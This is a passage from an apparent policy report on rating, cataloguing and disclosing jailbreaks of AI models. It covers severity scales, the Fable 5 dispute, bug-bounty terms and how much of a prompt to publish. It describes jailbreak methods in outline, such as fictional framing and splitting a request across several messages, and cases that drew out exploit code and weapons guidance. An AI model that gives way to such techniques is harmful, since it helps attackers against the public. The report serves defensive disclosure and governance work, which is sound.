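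White House adviser David Sacks gave a different account, writing that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Nolan (2026) quotes this account in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* and mentions a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, though the basis for that suspicion is unclear. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) had reviewed the finding and believed that people could strip away Fable 5's guardrails.

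Amazon has said little in public. Its spokesperson said governments often ask Amazon for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

Anthropic and the NSA could both have been right, because they were answering different questions. The NSA considered whether someone could get past the safeguards, and Anthropic considered what an attacker would gain by doing so. Anthropic's tests only partly answer its question. They show that weaker models could match what Amazon's researchers obtained, but a more ambitious attacker might have obtained more with the same technique. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, suggested testing this with unpatched software in which Mythos had found an exploitable flaw that GPT-5.5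 and Claude Opus 4.8 could not find. Testers would see whether someone using the jailbreak on Fable 5, without knowing where to look, did better than people using the weaker models.

An agreed scale would have made it clearer what Anthropic and the administration disagreed about, though it might not have prevented the shutdown. The two were already in a legal fight over military use of Anthropic's models, and Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

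### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft

Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it has been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and an assessor scores each one on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
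| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have | Widely available tools do the same job | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
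| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. One jailbreak might give even an expert hacker new abilities but take great skill with language models to use, while another might work for anyone but help only novices. Output quality also affects capability gain. If the model lists a hundred supposed flaws and only a few are real, the attacker needs expertise to pick them out, so the capability gain score is lower.

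The assessor then works out the rating in four steps:

1. Score the capability gain. If it is zero, stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.
2. Score the other three axes and add up all four scores.
3. Convert the total to a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.
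4. Decide whether to raise the level. The assessor may not lower it.

An assessor might raise the severity level if the jailbreak has already produced output that is dangerous in itself, such as details of a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. The assessor might also raise the level if the developer has no quick way to stop the jailbreak, or if attackers could combine it with other known weaknesses.

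On Anthropic's account, scoring of Amazon's finding would probably stop at step 1, because other models could do the same work. If Mowshowitz's experiment had shown that the jailbreak let people find flaws that weaker models missed, the capability gain would have been above zero and the other three axes would have counted too. Most of the June dispute is therefore about capability gain.

The other axes also have problems. For example, a jailbreak that needs many retries scores low on ease of weaponization, but a program can do the retrying with little human effort. The cost of an attack, which FAR.AI estimated for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, may be a better measure.

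A jailbreak's discoverability score depends partly on the catalogue itself. A secret technique scores zero and a public one scores the maximum, so an authority could raise a jailbreak's severity by publishing the technique in its record.

### Why the Log4Shell example falls to zero

Anthropic illustrates the scale with an imaginary model that someone jailbreaks to find Log4Shell. In two versions of the example, this happens in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then. The capability gain is therefore large, and the jailbreak gets a more severe rating. In another version, someone does the same thing today, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0.

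The rating can still fall in this way despite the rule against lowering it, because the rule only stops an assessor from going below the calculated level. Someone who reassesses the jailbreak later makes a new calculation with the tools available then.

Log4Shell still scores 10 under CVSS because an attacker who finds a computer with the faulty version of Log4j can still take it over. CVSS rates the flaw in the software, whereas CJS rates how much a jailbroken model adds to what an attacker can already do.

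A CJS rating can therefore fall without anyone fixing the jailbreak. Someone who sees a jailbreak go from high to informational might assume that the developer blocked it, when a competitor has actually released a model that does the same thing without being jailbroken. The assessor also has to decide whether a rival model counts as an available tool if people must jailbreak it first. Grok 4.5, for example, is easy to jailbreak. If such a model counts, the least protected model sets the baseline, and a developer with strong safeguards gets lower severity ratings because a competitor's safeguards are weak. Those ratings would correctly describe the extra danger to the public, but they would poorly measure how badly the developer's safeguards had failed.

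### 0DIN's formula

0DIN calculates a score from 0 to 10 under its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*. Multiplied out, the formula is:

JEF score = 2.5V + 1.5M + 3S + 3Q

Each variable runs from 0 to 1:

- V is the share of the tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects.
- M is the share of the tested models it affects.
- S, which 0DIN calls "retargetability", is the share of the tested subjects on which it works, or zero if users can't adapt it to other subjects.
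- Q, which 0DIN calls "fidelity", is the average quality of the forbidden output.

Suppose a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, and its output averages 80% for quality. The score is 1.5 + 1.05 + 2 + 2.4, or 6.95.

0DIN has standard tests that measure a jailbreak's output on illegal drugs, chemical and biological weapons, and copyrighted text. Most of them check whether an answer contains specific technical details, so a vague answer scores badly. Checking for details is easier to repeat than judging how much a jailbreak would help an expert. 0DIN considers three model families, including Grok, too willing to break the rules, so it also requires a jailbreak to work on at least one model outside them.

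The weights favour jailbreaks that affect many companies. 0DIN counts up to 5 vendors and 31 models. A jailbreak that unlocked every subject in one model, with perfect output, would score 2.5 × 1/5 + 1.5 × 1/31 + 3 + 3, or about 6.5. A jailbreak that got a copyrighted passage out of every model, and did nothing else, would score 2.5 + 1.5 + 0 + 3, or 7. (Both results assume that fidelity is averaged over successful outputs only.) The second score is higher because the formula gives copyright and weapons equal weight. This may be reasonable for a bug bounty, since a jailbreak that works on every model is more informative to 0DIN's customers, but a government would be unlikely to rank the two that way.

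The formula also doesn't account for what attackers can already do without the jailbreak, so a JEF score won't fall to zero once other tools give attackers the same capabilities. The score can still change with the list of models. If 0DIN tested the jailbreak in the first example on ten more models from the same vendors and it failed on all of them, M would halve and the score would drop from 6.95 to about 6.4. 0DIN acknowledges that its groups of models and subjects may change over time.

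### Other proposals

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists the rating's criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which resemble three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum is well placed to spread a common scale among developers. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws such as jailbreaks.

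OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, whose author is a founding member of the project, describes a numerical score with factors for exploitability and an online calculator. Besides jailbreaks, AIVSS covers poisoned training data and AI agents that act against their users' aims, and OWASP is starting with the risks of agents. A catalogue of all AI flaws could use a scale this broad, but an assessor would have to compare very different kinds of harm.

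The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, wants the government to do the assessing. In CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate its severity. The proposal has four axes:

| CNAS axis | From least to most serious | Nearest CJS axis |
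|---|---|---|
| Universality | Works for one prompt, for many in one subject, or across several subjects | Breadth |
| Depth | Works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that an agent carries out | None |
| Unlocks | Reveals harmless or already available material, or enables severe harm that was otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | Only one sophisticated team can do it, or anyone can copy a published prompt | Discoverability |

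Depth is a useful addition to Anthropic's axes because a jailbreak that wears off after one answer is of limited use to someone who wants an agent to carry out a whole attack. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute took hours to find a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges, but days to extend it to longer agent tasks. An assessor with only Anthropic's axes would have to record this difference under breadth or ease of weaponization.

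CNAS also wants the response to depend on the assessment. The options range from patching the jailbreak, through limiting access to people who have proved their identity, to shutting off public access. In June the government went almost straight to the last option.

### Should developers rate their own models?

Resilient Cyber argues that a severity scale run by AI companies will lack credibility, just as one run by software makers would. The companies have an interest in low ratings. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and co-authors, says that developers listen when FAR.AI reports a vulnerability but dispute its severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

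Anthropic's rule against lowering a rating offers some protection, since a company can't calculate a high level and then argue it down. But the company still chooses the scores that go into the calculation, and if it scores the capability gain at zero, the rest of the scale doesn't matter.

Only developers know which classifiers were running and can search their logs for other people using the same technique. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose. Outsiders are better able to check the capability gain, because they can give the same task to other models. Anthropic named the eight models on which it reproduced the exploit demonstration, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat that test.

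Giving the scoring to someone else would not remove the conflicts of interest. The government was in a legal dispute with Anthropic when it judged Fable 5 too dangerous, and Amazon both invests in Anthropic and makes competing models. Resilient Cyber would prefer a body such as OWASP to maintain the scale. Even then, someone would have to run the tests for each jailbreak, and readers should know who ran them.

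### What one number hides

The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in some products than in others. Resilient Cyber compares a customer service chatbot with an agent that can change a company's live computer systems. Jailbreaking the chatbot may produce only embarrassing text, while the same jailbreak on the agent could shut the company down. None of CJS's four axes covers what the model can access.

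A developer can't know every setting in which people use its model, so it can reasonably leave this part of the scoring to the businesses that deploy it. CVSS works in much the same way. The published score covers the flaw, and each organisation is supposed to adjust it for its own systems. But Resilient Cyber says most organisations never did, and it expects the same with jailbreaks.

A severity rating may not reflect what matters to a customer. The pupil's trick against the school's homework assistant would be rated CJS-0 because it gives nobody any new ability to attack computers, but for the school it defeats the main rule the product was supposed to enforce. The CJS draft isn't meant for such cases, so a catalogue that accepted them would have to use another scale or leave them unscored.

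Adding up the axis scores also loses information. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 1 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability. Another scores 1, 1, 2 and 2. Both total 6 and start at the same level. The developer should repair the first quickly, while it is still secret. Attackers may have been using the second for weeks, so the developer should also search its logs. A record that kept only the final level would not distinguish the two.

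### The lesson of CVSS

CVSS scores describe how bad a flaw could be, but many organisations have used them to decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone reduced risk no more than choosing at random. The score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or an attacker can reach the affected computer.

Security specialists have developed other tools to fill these gaps. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given CVE-listed vulnerability in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations using EPSS can cover the same amount of risk with about an eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based strategy needs. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the numerical score with a series of questions that lead to a decision.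 CISA's non-numerical assessment of Log4Shell is an example. CISA has also replaced CVSS with SSVC in its directive on how quickly federal agencies must repair flaws.

Jailbreak ratings could be misused in the same way. For example, if a regulator required developers to fix every jailbreak rated CJS-3 or above within a week, developers would have a strong reason to argue for CJS-2. An equivalent of EPSS would also be hard to build for hosted models, because most of the evidence of exploitation is in the providers' private logs.

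Anthropic's draft avoids part of the problem because, unlike a basic CVSS score, it considers what attackers can already do and whether they can get the technique. Anthropic also proposes to respond immediately to the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. But active use is not one of the four axes. A catalogue should record it separately, because a moderate jailbreak in daily use may be more urgent than a serious one that only its finder knows.

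Despite these limits, scores are still worth using, with care. In June the two sides had only words such as "narrow" and "serious", which each could interpret as it liked. If both had scored Amazon's finding on the same four axes, an outsider could at least have seen whether they disagreed about the capability gain, the breadth or something else, and which test would settle the disagreement.

### What to store with the score

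For a score to make sense a year later, a catalogue needs to store three things with it:

- **The date of the assessment.** A rating of the imaginary Log4Shell jailbreak is meaningless unless the reader knows whether it dates from 2021 or today.
- **The baseline.** For CJS this means the tools and models that the assessor compared with the jailbroken one, including their versions, their settings and whether they had to be jailbroken too. For JEF it means the lists of vendors, models and subjects.
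- **The assessor.** Readers need to know who chose the scores, what access they had and whether they had a stake in the result.

The catalogue should also name the scale and version used for each score, since CJS and AIVSS are both still drafts. It should keep the separate axis scores and, when someone reassesses a jailbreak, show the new score beside the old one. Readers could then trace a fall in the rating to a repair, a change in the baseline or a different assessor.

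A record of Amazon's finding could list Anthropic's assessment of 30 June 2026, with a capability gain of zero and, for the exploit demonstration, the eight models as the baseline. The NSA could add its own with a different score. A single CVE number can already have two different severity scores, as EchoLeak's does.

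## What is lost when a jailbreak is described briefly and its prompt withheld?

To check Anthropic's score for Amazon's finding, an outsider would need the prompts Amazon's researchers used. Those prompts might also help an attacker, because for most jailbreaks the text needed to reproduce the finding is the attack itself.

### Why prompts are riskier to publish than software flaws

A description of a software flaw usually leaves out much of what an attack needs. Apache's description of Log4Shell names the faulty feature and what the attacker must control, but an attacker still has to build an exploit. Even the specialists who worked with Mu and colleagues could at first reproduce only 55% of the flaws they read about. Anthropic notes that people can sometimes build an attack from a public report or from the patch itself, but once a patch exists, people running the software can install it.

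Someone who copies a jailbreak prompt may only need to swap in their own request. Only the provider can patch a hosted model, but the patch reaches every user at once, whereas some owners of ordinary software take months to install one. A published prompt could therefore stop working on the patched model quite quickly. But it may still work on other companies' models, and downloaded copies of an open-weight model never get the patch.

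*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) proposes deciding what to publish by asking whether the information only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, skill or resources needed to exploit it. It would allow testers to publish overall results, system versions, broad attack categories, scoring methods and sanitised examples. Before releasing more, they should consider how severe the weakness is, whether it carries over to other models, and whether anyone can patch it.

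Researchers differ on whether to publish jailbreak prompts. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over long conversations, names the general strategies that jailbroke models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, such as presenting a request as academic or as part of a simulation. It leaves out the prompts, but researchers can ask the author for them. *Blind Compliance* (2026), which compares jailbreaking with coercive control, reproduces a jailbreak in full. Its authors say they couldn't have analysed the wording otherwise, and that jailbreaks already circulate freely among enthusiasts.

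Printing a jailbreak prompt and withholding it are both defensible, because reprinting a public prompt adds less danger than releasing a private one. A catalogue should therefore record whether a jailbreak is already public. People who receive AI flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to decide what to handle first. Of the 12 forms in the comparison, only CERT's and Google's ask for it.

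Withholding the prompt also gives less protection than it might seem to, because a detailed enough description of the method can be almost as useful to an attacker. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) used AI models to rebuild 30 published attacks, eight of them from the papers' text alone.

### One jailbreak at three levels of detail

Suppose a researcher jailbreaks an imaginary hosted model called Heron 4, getting it to write attack code for known software flaws. A catalogue could publish a single sentence: "Heron 4 writes attack code when a user presents the request as part of a story." Or it could publish a structured entry:

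| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technique family | Fictional scenario, with the request spread over several messages |
| Model snapshot | Heron 4, dated version of 3 March 2026 |
| Access route | Programming interface, with no operator's system prompt |
| Settings | Default reasoning level, new standard account |
| Requests | Attack code for 20 published flaws, listed by CVE number |
| Trials and successes | 10 tries per flaw; 124 of 200 tries succeeded, and 17 of the 20 flaws gave at least one success |
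| Judging method | The researcher ran the code on an isolated test machine |
| Date of test | 12 March 2026 |
| Already public? | No |

The entry should record the type of account used because providers may treat users differently. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to make adjustments for users it flags as potentially high risk. A jailbreak might therefore fail for a tester with a long history of attacks but work for a new user.

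The third level is a restricted file, open only to the developer and approved testers. It holds the exact messages, the full transcripts, the code that Heron 4 wrote and the session identifiers.

| What a reader may want to do | One sentence | Structured entry | Restricted file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell whether another model is affected | No | Only by inventing a similar attack | Yes, if the same messages work on it |
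| Recognise a duplicate | No | Can rule out some candidates | Often, though it takes judgement |
| Verify a fix | No | Weakly | Yes for the original wording, and variants can test the rest |
| Audit the severity | No | Partly | Mostly |

Someone who runs a different model, Plover 2, might wonder if it has the same weakness. With only the sentence, they could try a story of their own, but they would learn little from a refusal, because their story might be worse than the researcher's. The structured entry would help them match the settings and the number of tries, but they would still have to guess the wording. With the file, they could send Plover 2 the same messages and, if those worked, know that it has the weakness. If the messages failed, a slightly altered version might still work.

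Now suppose the developer announces a repair in April. A reader of the structured entry writes their own version of the attack, which succeeds in 3 of 200 tries. The repair might have worked, or their version might have done just as badly in March. They can check by running it on the March snapshot, if the developer still offers it. A tester with the file starts with the original messages, which now fail in all 200 tries. The tester then rewrites the story but keeps its structure, and 58 of 200 tries succeed. This shows that the developer has blocked the original wording but left much of the weakness in place. Someone who had never seen the original messages would have found it much harder to write a variant close enough to discover this.

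The structured entry is most useful for auditing severity. A reader can see that the jailbreak works on many flaws, and can ask other models to write code for the same 20 flaws. If those models do it without a jailbreak, the capability gain is small. This check is possible because a list of published flaws is safe to print, whereas a list of questions about biological weapons might not be. The entry doesn't show how much skilled help the researcher gave Heron 4. That help affects how easily others could use the technique, and an assessor needs the transcripts to judge it.

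Developers also need this material. OpenAI pays more for high-quality reports of software flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company wants a reliable proof of concept because it helps engineers isolate the bug, see when someone can exploit it and judge the harm. But a collection of working jailbreaks would attract thieves. Longpre and colleagues warn that any central store of unrepaired flaws would be a target, which is one reason FLARE-AI keeps no reports.

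Even the exact prompt may not settle whether a jailbreak works. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Mindgard found that a prompt that got ChatGPT to produce graphic sexual and violent images also worked on Grok. Axios reviewed the prompt and tried it, but Grok repeatedly refused (*Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026). Mindgard sent Axios a video of the prompt working and said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. With a count of trials and successes, the journalists would have known how many times to try.

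### When are two jailbreaks the same?

Suppose a second researcher reports a jailbreak of Heron 4 that also uses a story, but with different characters and part of the request disguised. The developer has to decide whether the two reports describe the same jailbreak.

The technique family alone is too broad to identify a jailbreak. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) uses seven families of jailbreak to classify conversations from a contest to break a model's safeguards. One family, which covers impersonation and fictional scenarios, accounts for 696 conversations, or 51% of the total. If that contest is typical, an entry that gave only that family would match about half of all attacks.

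A prompt's exact text is too narrow a basis for identifying a jailbreak. A catalogue could publish a hash of a secret prompt, so that anyone with the same prompt could confirm the match without revealing it. But a researcher whose version differed by one comma would get a different hash.

Timm and colleagues use a measure that falls between these extremes. They built their jailbreaks from a fixed set of component techniques, so they could compare any two by their parts. They first set aside any component that every jailbreak in the pool uses. The similarity of two jailbreaks is then the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either:

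similarity = shared components ÷ all components in the pair

If one jailbreak uses components A, B and C and another uses B, C and D, they share two of the four components, so their similarity is 0.5. Timm and colleagues use this measure to avoid counting near-copies as separate discoveries. For two jailbreaks with equal weight, the adjusted count is 4 ÷ (2 + 2 × 0.5), or about 1.3. The count would be 1 if the jailbreaks were identical and 2 if they had nothing in common.

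A fraction works for statistics, but a numbering authority has to decide whether to issue one number or two. Suppose it treats a similarity of 0.5 or more as a match, and a third jailbreak uses C, D and E. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third share only one component of five. The authority would have to give all three the same number or give different numbers to two that match. The measure also depends on knowing the components. People who write jailbreaks by hand don't pick components from a list, and two assessors might break the same prompt down differently.

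Under the CVE Program's test of independent fixes, the answer would depend on which repair Heron 4's developer chose, as with the school's homework assistant. Outsiders can inspect the code of open-source software and dispute the answer, but when a model is hosted, only its developer knows what the repair changed.

Anthropic's bounty for ordinary security flaws shows what can happen when the developer decides which reports describe the same flaw. Under its terms of 7 May 2026, only the first reproducible report of a flaw earns a reward, and several flaws with one underlying cause earn one bounty. Anthropic also warned that it was working on a broad repair for ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding tool, and would probably close new reports as duplicates if that repair would cover them. Two different tricks could then count as the same flaw because of an unfinished repair.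 This is a reasonable way to share out rewards, but a public catalogue that used the same rule would have to renumber its entries whenever a developer changed its plans.

Jailbreaks that work on more than one model are even harder to count. OpenAI and SpaceXAI each have to fix their own model, so Mindgard's prompt would seem to need two numbers under the CVE counting rules. But someone who comes across the prompt would want to look it up once and see every model it has worked on.

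An authority could give the technique one number and list dated results for each model under it. When two entries partly match, it could record the overlap, as Mann and Christey suggested in 1999. If testing later showed that two numbers covered the same jailbreak, the authority could retire one and refer readers to the other, much as CNAs reject duplicate CVE records. Someone with access to both restricted files would have to make these comparisons.

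Whether a jailbreak is new can also determine whether anyone reports it. *ADVERSA* was published without prior notice to any of the three developers, on the grounds that its strategies were already well known. They may be, but readers can't check without the prompts. Even a well-known strategy can expose a weakness that a developer thought it had fixed.

### Can outside links supply the missing detail?

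CVE records depend on linked pages for detail, and many of those links stop working. A jailbreak record could link to three main kinds of page, each with drawbacks.

| Page | How long it lasts | Detail | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Usually for good | Ranges from general strategies to full prompts | Depends on the prompts, and hard to withdraw |
| Social media post | Until the author or site removes it | May give the prompt but few test conditions | High, especially before a repair |
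| Developer's notice | As long as the developer keeps it up | Often the effect and the repair, without the method | Low |

A link to *ADVERSA* would lead to a stable page without the prompts, so readers would depend on one person to answer requests for them. *Jailbreak Foundry* compared its results with the originals and found that even papers that explain their methods fully may omit settings such as the number of retries.

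Social media posts may include what the papers leave out. Longpre and colleagues say that people post many jailbreaks there, sometimes irresponsibly, partly because the proper reporting routes are confusing. But readers can rarely tell from a post whether the jailbreak works. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* says that neither side in disputes over jailbreaks offers much reproducible evidence, and that people tend to settle them by deciding whom they trust.

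A developer's notice is the safest source to link to, but it may be the least informative. For example, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks, but this doesn't show whether a particular jailbreak still works.

The CVE Program's planned archive of linked pages would protect records from dead links. For jailbreaks, it could also preserve a prompt that its author deleted because it was dangerous. An authority could keep such copies in the restricted file and put only a description on the public page.

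Some material, such as sexual images of children, shouldn't go into any file, because possessing it can be illegal even as evidence of a flaw. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give guidance on this. A tester who reruns an image jailbreak may also create the illegal material again. Mindgard's Peter Garraghan told Axios that further testing of the Grok prompt would probably turn up images that would "trigger police at your door". For such a jailbreak, the authority would have to rely on a written description.

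### Where finders can report a jailbreak

A catalogue also depends on what finders are free to disclose. In August 2026, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety programme MATS, described the main developers' reporting channels. The table combines their account with the developers' own terms.

| Developer and subject | Route | Reward | May the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
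| OpenAI, biology | Private programme, by application | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic, biology and other weapons-related subjects | Private programme, by application or invitation | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks using Fable 5 | Open to anyone | None | Yes, once both sides agree on the timing |
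| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | None | No terms for jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | None | No terms for jailbreaks |
| Meta | Excluded from its disclosure programme | None | No terms for jailbreaks |

OpenAI's biology programme began as a temporary contest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* required a single prompt that got answers to five questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The confidentiality agreement covered "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, moved the scope to GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The company has offered up to $172,000 for software flaws since November. Participants in the biology programme still sign a confidentiality agreement.

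OpenAI also has a public programme for AI safety problems, but jailbreaks are out of scope. At the launch in March, OpenAI (2026) said the programme would accept prompt injections that hijack another person's agent, provided they work at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post, objects that a flaw can do great damage even if it works only once. The post also argues that nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the programme is fair, because OpenAI doesn't explain which reports it accepts and rejects.

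Anthropic's private programme grew out of a 2025 invitation, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, to find universal jailbreaks in classifiers it hadn't yet released. Its newer cyber programme is much more open, since finders don't sign a confidentiality agreement and may report the same jailbreak to any other company whose model it affects. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suspect that the difference reflects pressure on Anthropic after the Fable 5 shutdown, since biological weapons are hardly a lesser risk. Anthropic's bounty terms give an email address for reporting jailbreaks on other subjects and ask for enough detail to repeat the test.

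Google left jailbreaks out of the AI bounty it launched in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, though it encourages people to report them inside its products. When Gleave and Barton-Cooper tried this, they could mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint about it, but they could not describe a method that works on many requests. They received no acknowledgement after using the feedback button, and the legal form came with a warning that Google might not act.

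SpaceXAI's security contact file, which dates from when the company was called xAI, directs jailbreak reports to its safety team by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the team about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that Grok would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) listed no bounty for jailbreaks at the Chinese developer DeepSeek in July 2025.

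People who find jailbreaks can also report them to 0DIN. Its *Program Scope* lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards, compared with $15,000 for extracting its weights.

These terms could keep a jailbreak out of a catalogue entirely. OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 contest covered findings as well as prompts, so a participant would have needed permission to publish even the one-sentence entry. An authority would see most of the jailbreaks that finders post openly or report through Anthropic's cyber programme, but few of those that earn the largest rewards.

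### The argument over secrecy

Gleave and Barton-Cooper accept that developers have a good reason to keep an unrepaired jailbreak quiet. If a finder publishes the prompt first, attackers can use it to collect dangerous information before the developer reacts. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models.

This reason weakens once the developer has repaired the jailbreak, but Anthropic's private agreement covers "even resolved ones". Gleave and Barton-Cooper conclude that such agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. They add that a finder bound by one may be barred from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign away their freedom to speak "for the privilege of telling an organization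 what's wrong with them".

Google gives a different reason for excluding jailbreaks from its bounty. It says fixing them requires "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. The Fable 5 episode partly supports each side, since Anthropic trained its new classifier in less than three weeks but had to accept more false alarms.

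Legal risk may also discourage companies from acknowledging reports. Gleave and Barton-Cooper quote a warning from legal scholars that a written record of a model's dangers could "help plaintiffs establish negligence". Legal risk is only a guess at why SpaceXAI stayed silent, and a short-staffed safety team could also explain it. A public catalogue would make such silence harder to maintain, which would give a company worried about lawsuits another reason not to take part.

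Secrecy also carries risks. Some skilled testers refuse to sign non-disclosure agreements, and others post their findings on social media, where attackers can read them. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid routes, a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak on the black market. Finders outside the official programmes also take a legal risk, because trying to get harmful answers breaks the developers' usage rules, and the usual promises not to sue researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

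Anthropic argues that disclosing software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. The argument is weaker for jailbreaks of hosted models, because only a few companies can fix them and whoever finds one can warn those companies privately. Customers and governments would still benefit from knowing how often a model's safeguards fail and how quickly its developer responds, but they don't need the prompt for that.

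Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose that confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let finders publish a general account after a repair or a fixed delay. Finders could tell governments and other affected developers before then. Under those terms, the researcher who jailbroke Heron 4 could publish most of the structured entry and leave the transcripts in the restricted file. If the jailbreak also worked on Plover 2, the researcher would ideally wait to publish until Plover 2's developer had also repaired it, since attackers would learn from the entry what kind of story to try.

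## Who would assign the numbers, and who would pay?

If the developer of Heron 4 denies that a reported jailbreak works, somebody has to settle the dispute, and somebody has to pay for the tests. The CVE Program lets a product's maker judge a report first, and the US government pays for the central organisation. Both arrangements have caused problems with ordinary software.

### When the maker is also the numbering authority

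A company that numbers flaws in its own products has an incentive to number few of them, because customers and competitors can count the records. But it also knows those products best, which is probably why developers rarely objected to the numbers that Schloegel and colleagues checked from such CNAs.

The CVE Program's rules slightly favour findings that a vulnerability exists. Other CNAs should accept such a finding from a supplier, but they need not give the same weight to a finding that there is none. Under the 2024 rules, the parties to a disagreement should try to settle it themselves before starting the formal dispute procedure. Disputes about a CNA's scope go to the Roots that supervise CNAs, and then to the CVE Board if the Roots can't resolve them.

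One weakness is that MITRE is the programme's secretariat, a Top-Level Root and a CNA of last resort, so someone who objects to a number MITRE assigned may be appealing to another part of MITRE. The programme is still working out how to handle conflicts of interest among its members. In January 2026 a conduct complaint led the CVE Board to discuss changes to its complaints procedure, and members wanted to keep anyone with a conflict out of the decision.

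The conflict is sharper for a hosted model. Suppose the dispute over Heron 4 reaches a Root. If Heron 4 were open-source software, the Root could read the code, as Khartskhaev did with the invented SQLite flaws. If it were a commercial program, the Root could at least install the version in question. Because Heron 4 is hosted, the Root would have to ask the developer which classifiers were running in March and what the logs contain. The developer, itself a party to the dispute, would hold most of the evidence and could change the model in the meantime.

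OpenAI's policy shows how much a developer can decide for itself. It excludes jailbreaks and covers only vulnerabilities discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes. A serious flaw that OpenAI's staff find and fix might therefore never get a number.

An arbiter would need access to confidential data, as the appeal panel in Coordinated Flaw Disclosure would have. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) suggests a milder remedy, in which an independent expert would hear appeals about severity. A developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and it would have to include each override in published statistics. The developer could still reject a finding, but outsiders could see how often it did so.

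### The contract behind CVE

CNAs pay their own costs. MITRE's central work depends on a contract with CISA, and on 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract would run out the next day. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025), MITRE said the website would stay up but no new CVEs would be added after 16 April. MITRE expected harm to national databases, security tools and the teams that respond to attacks.

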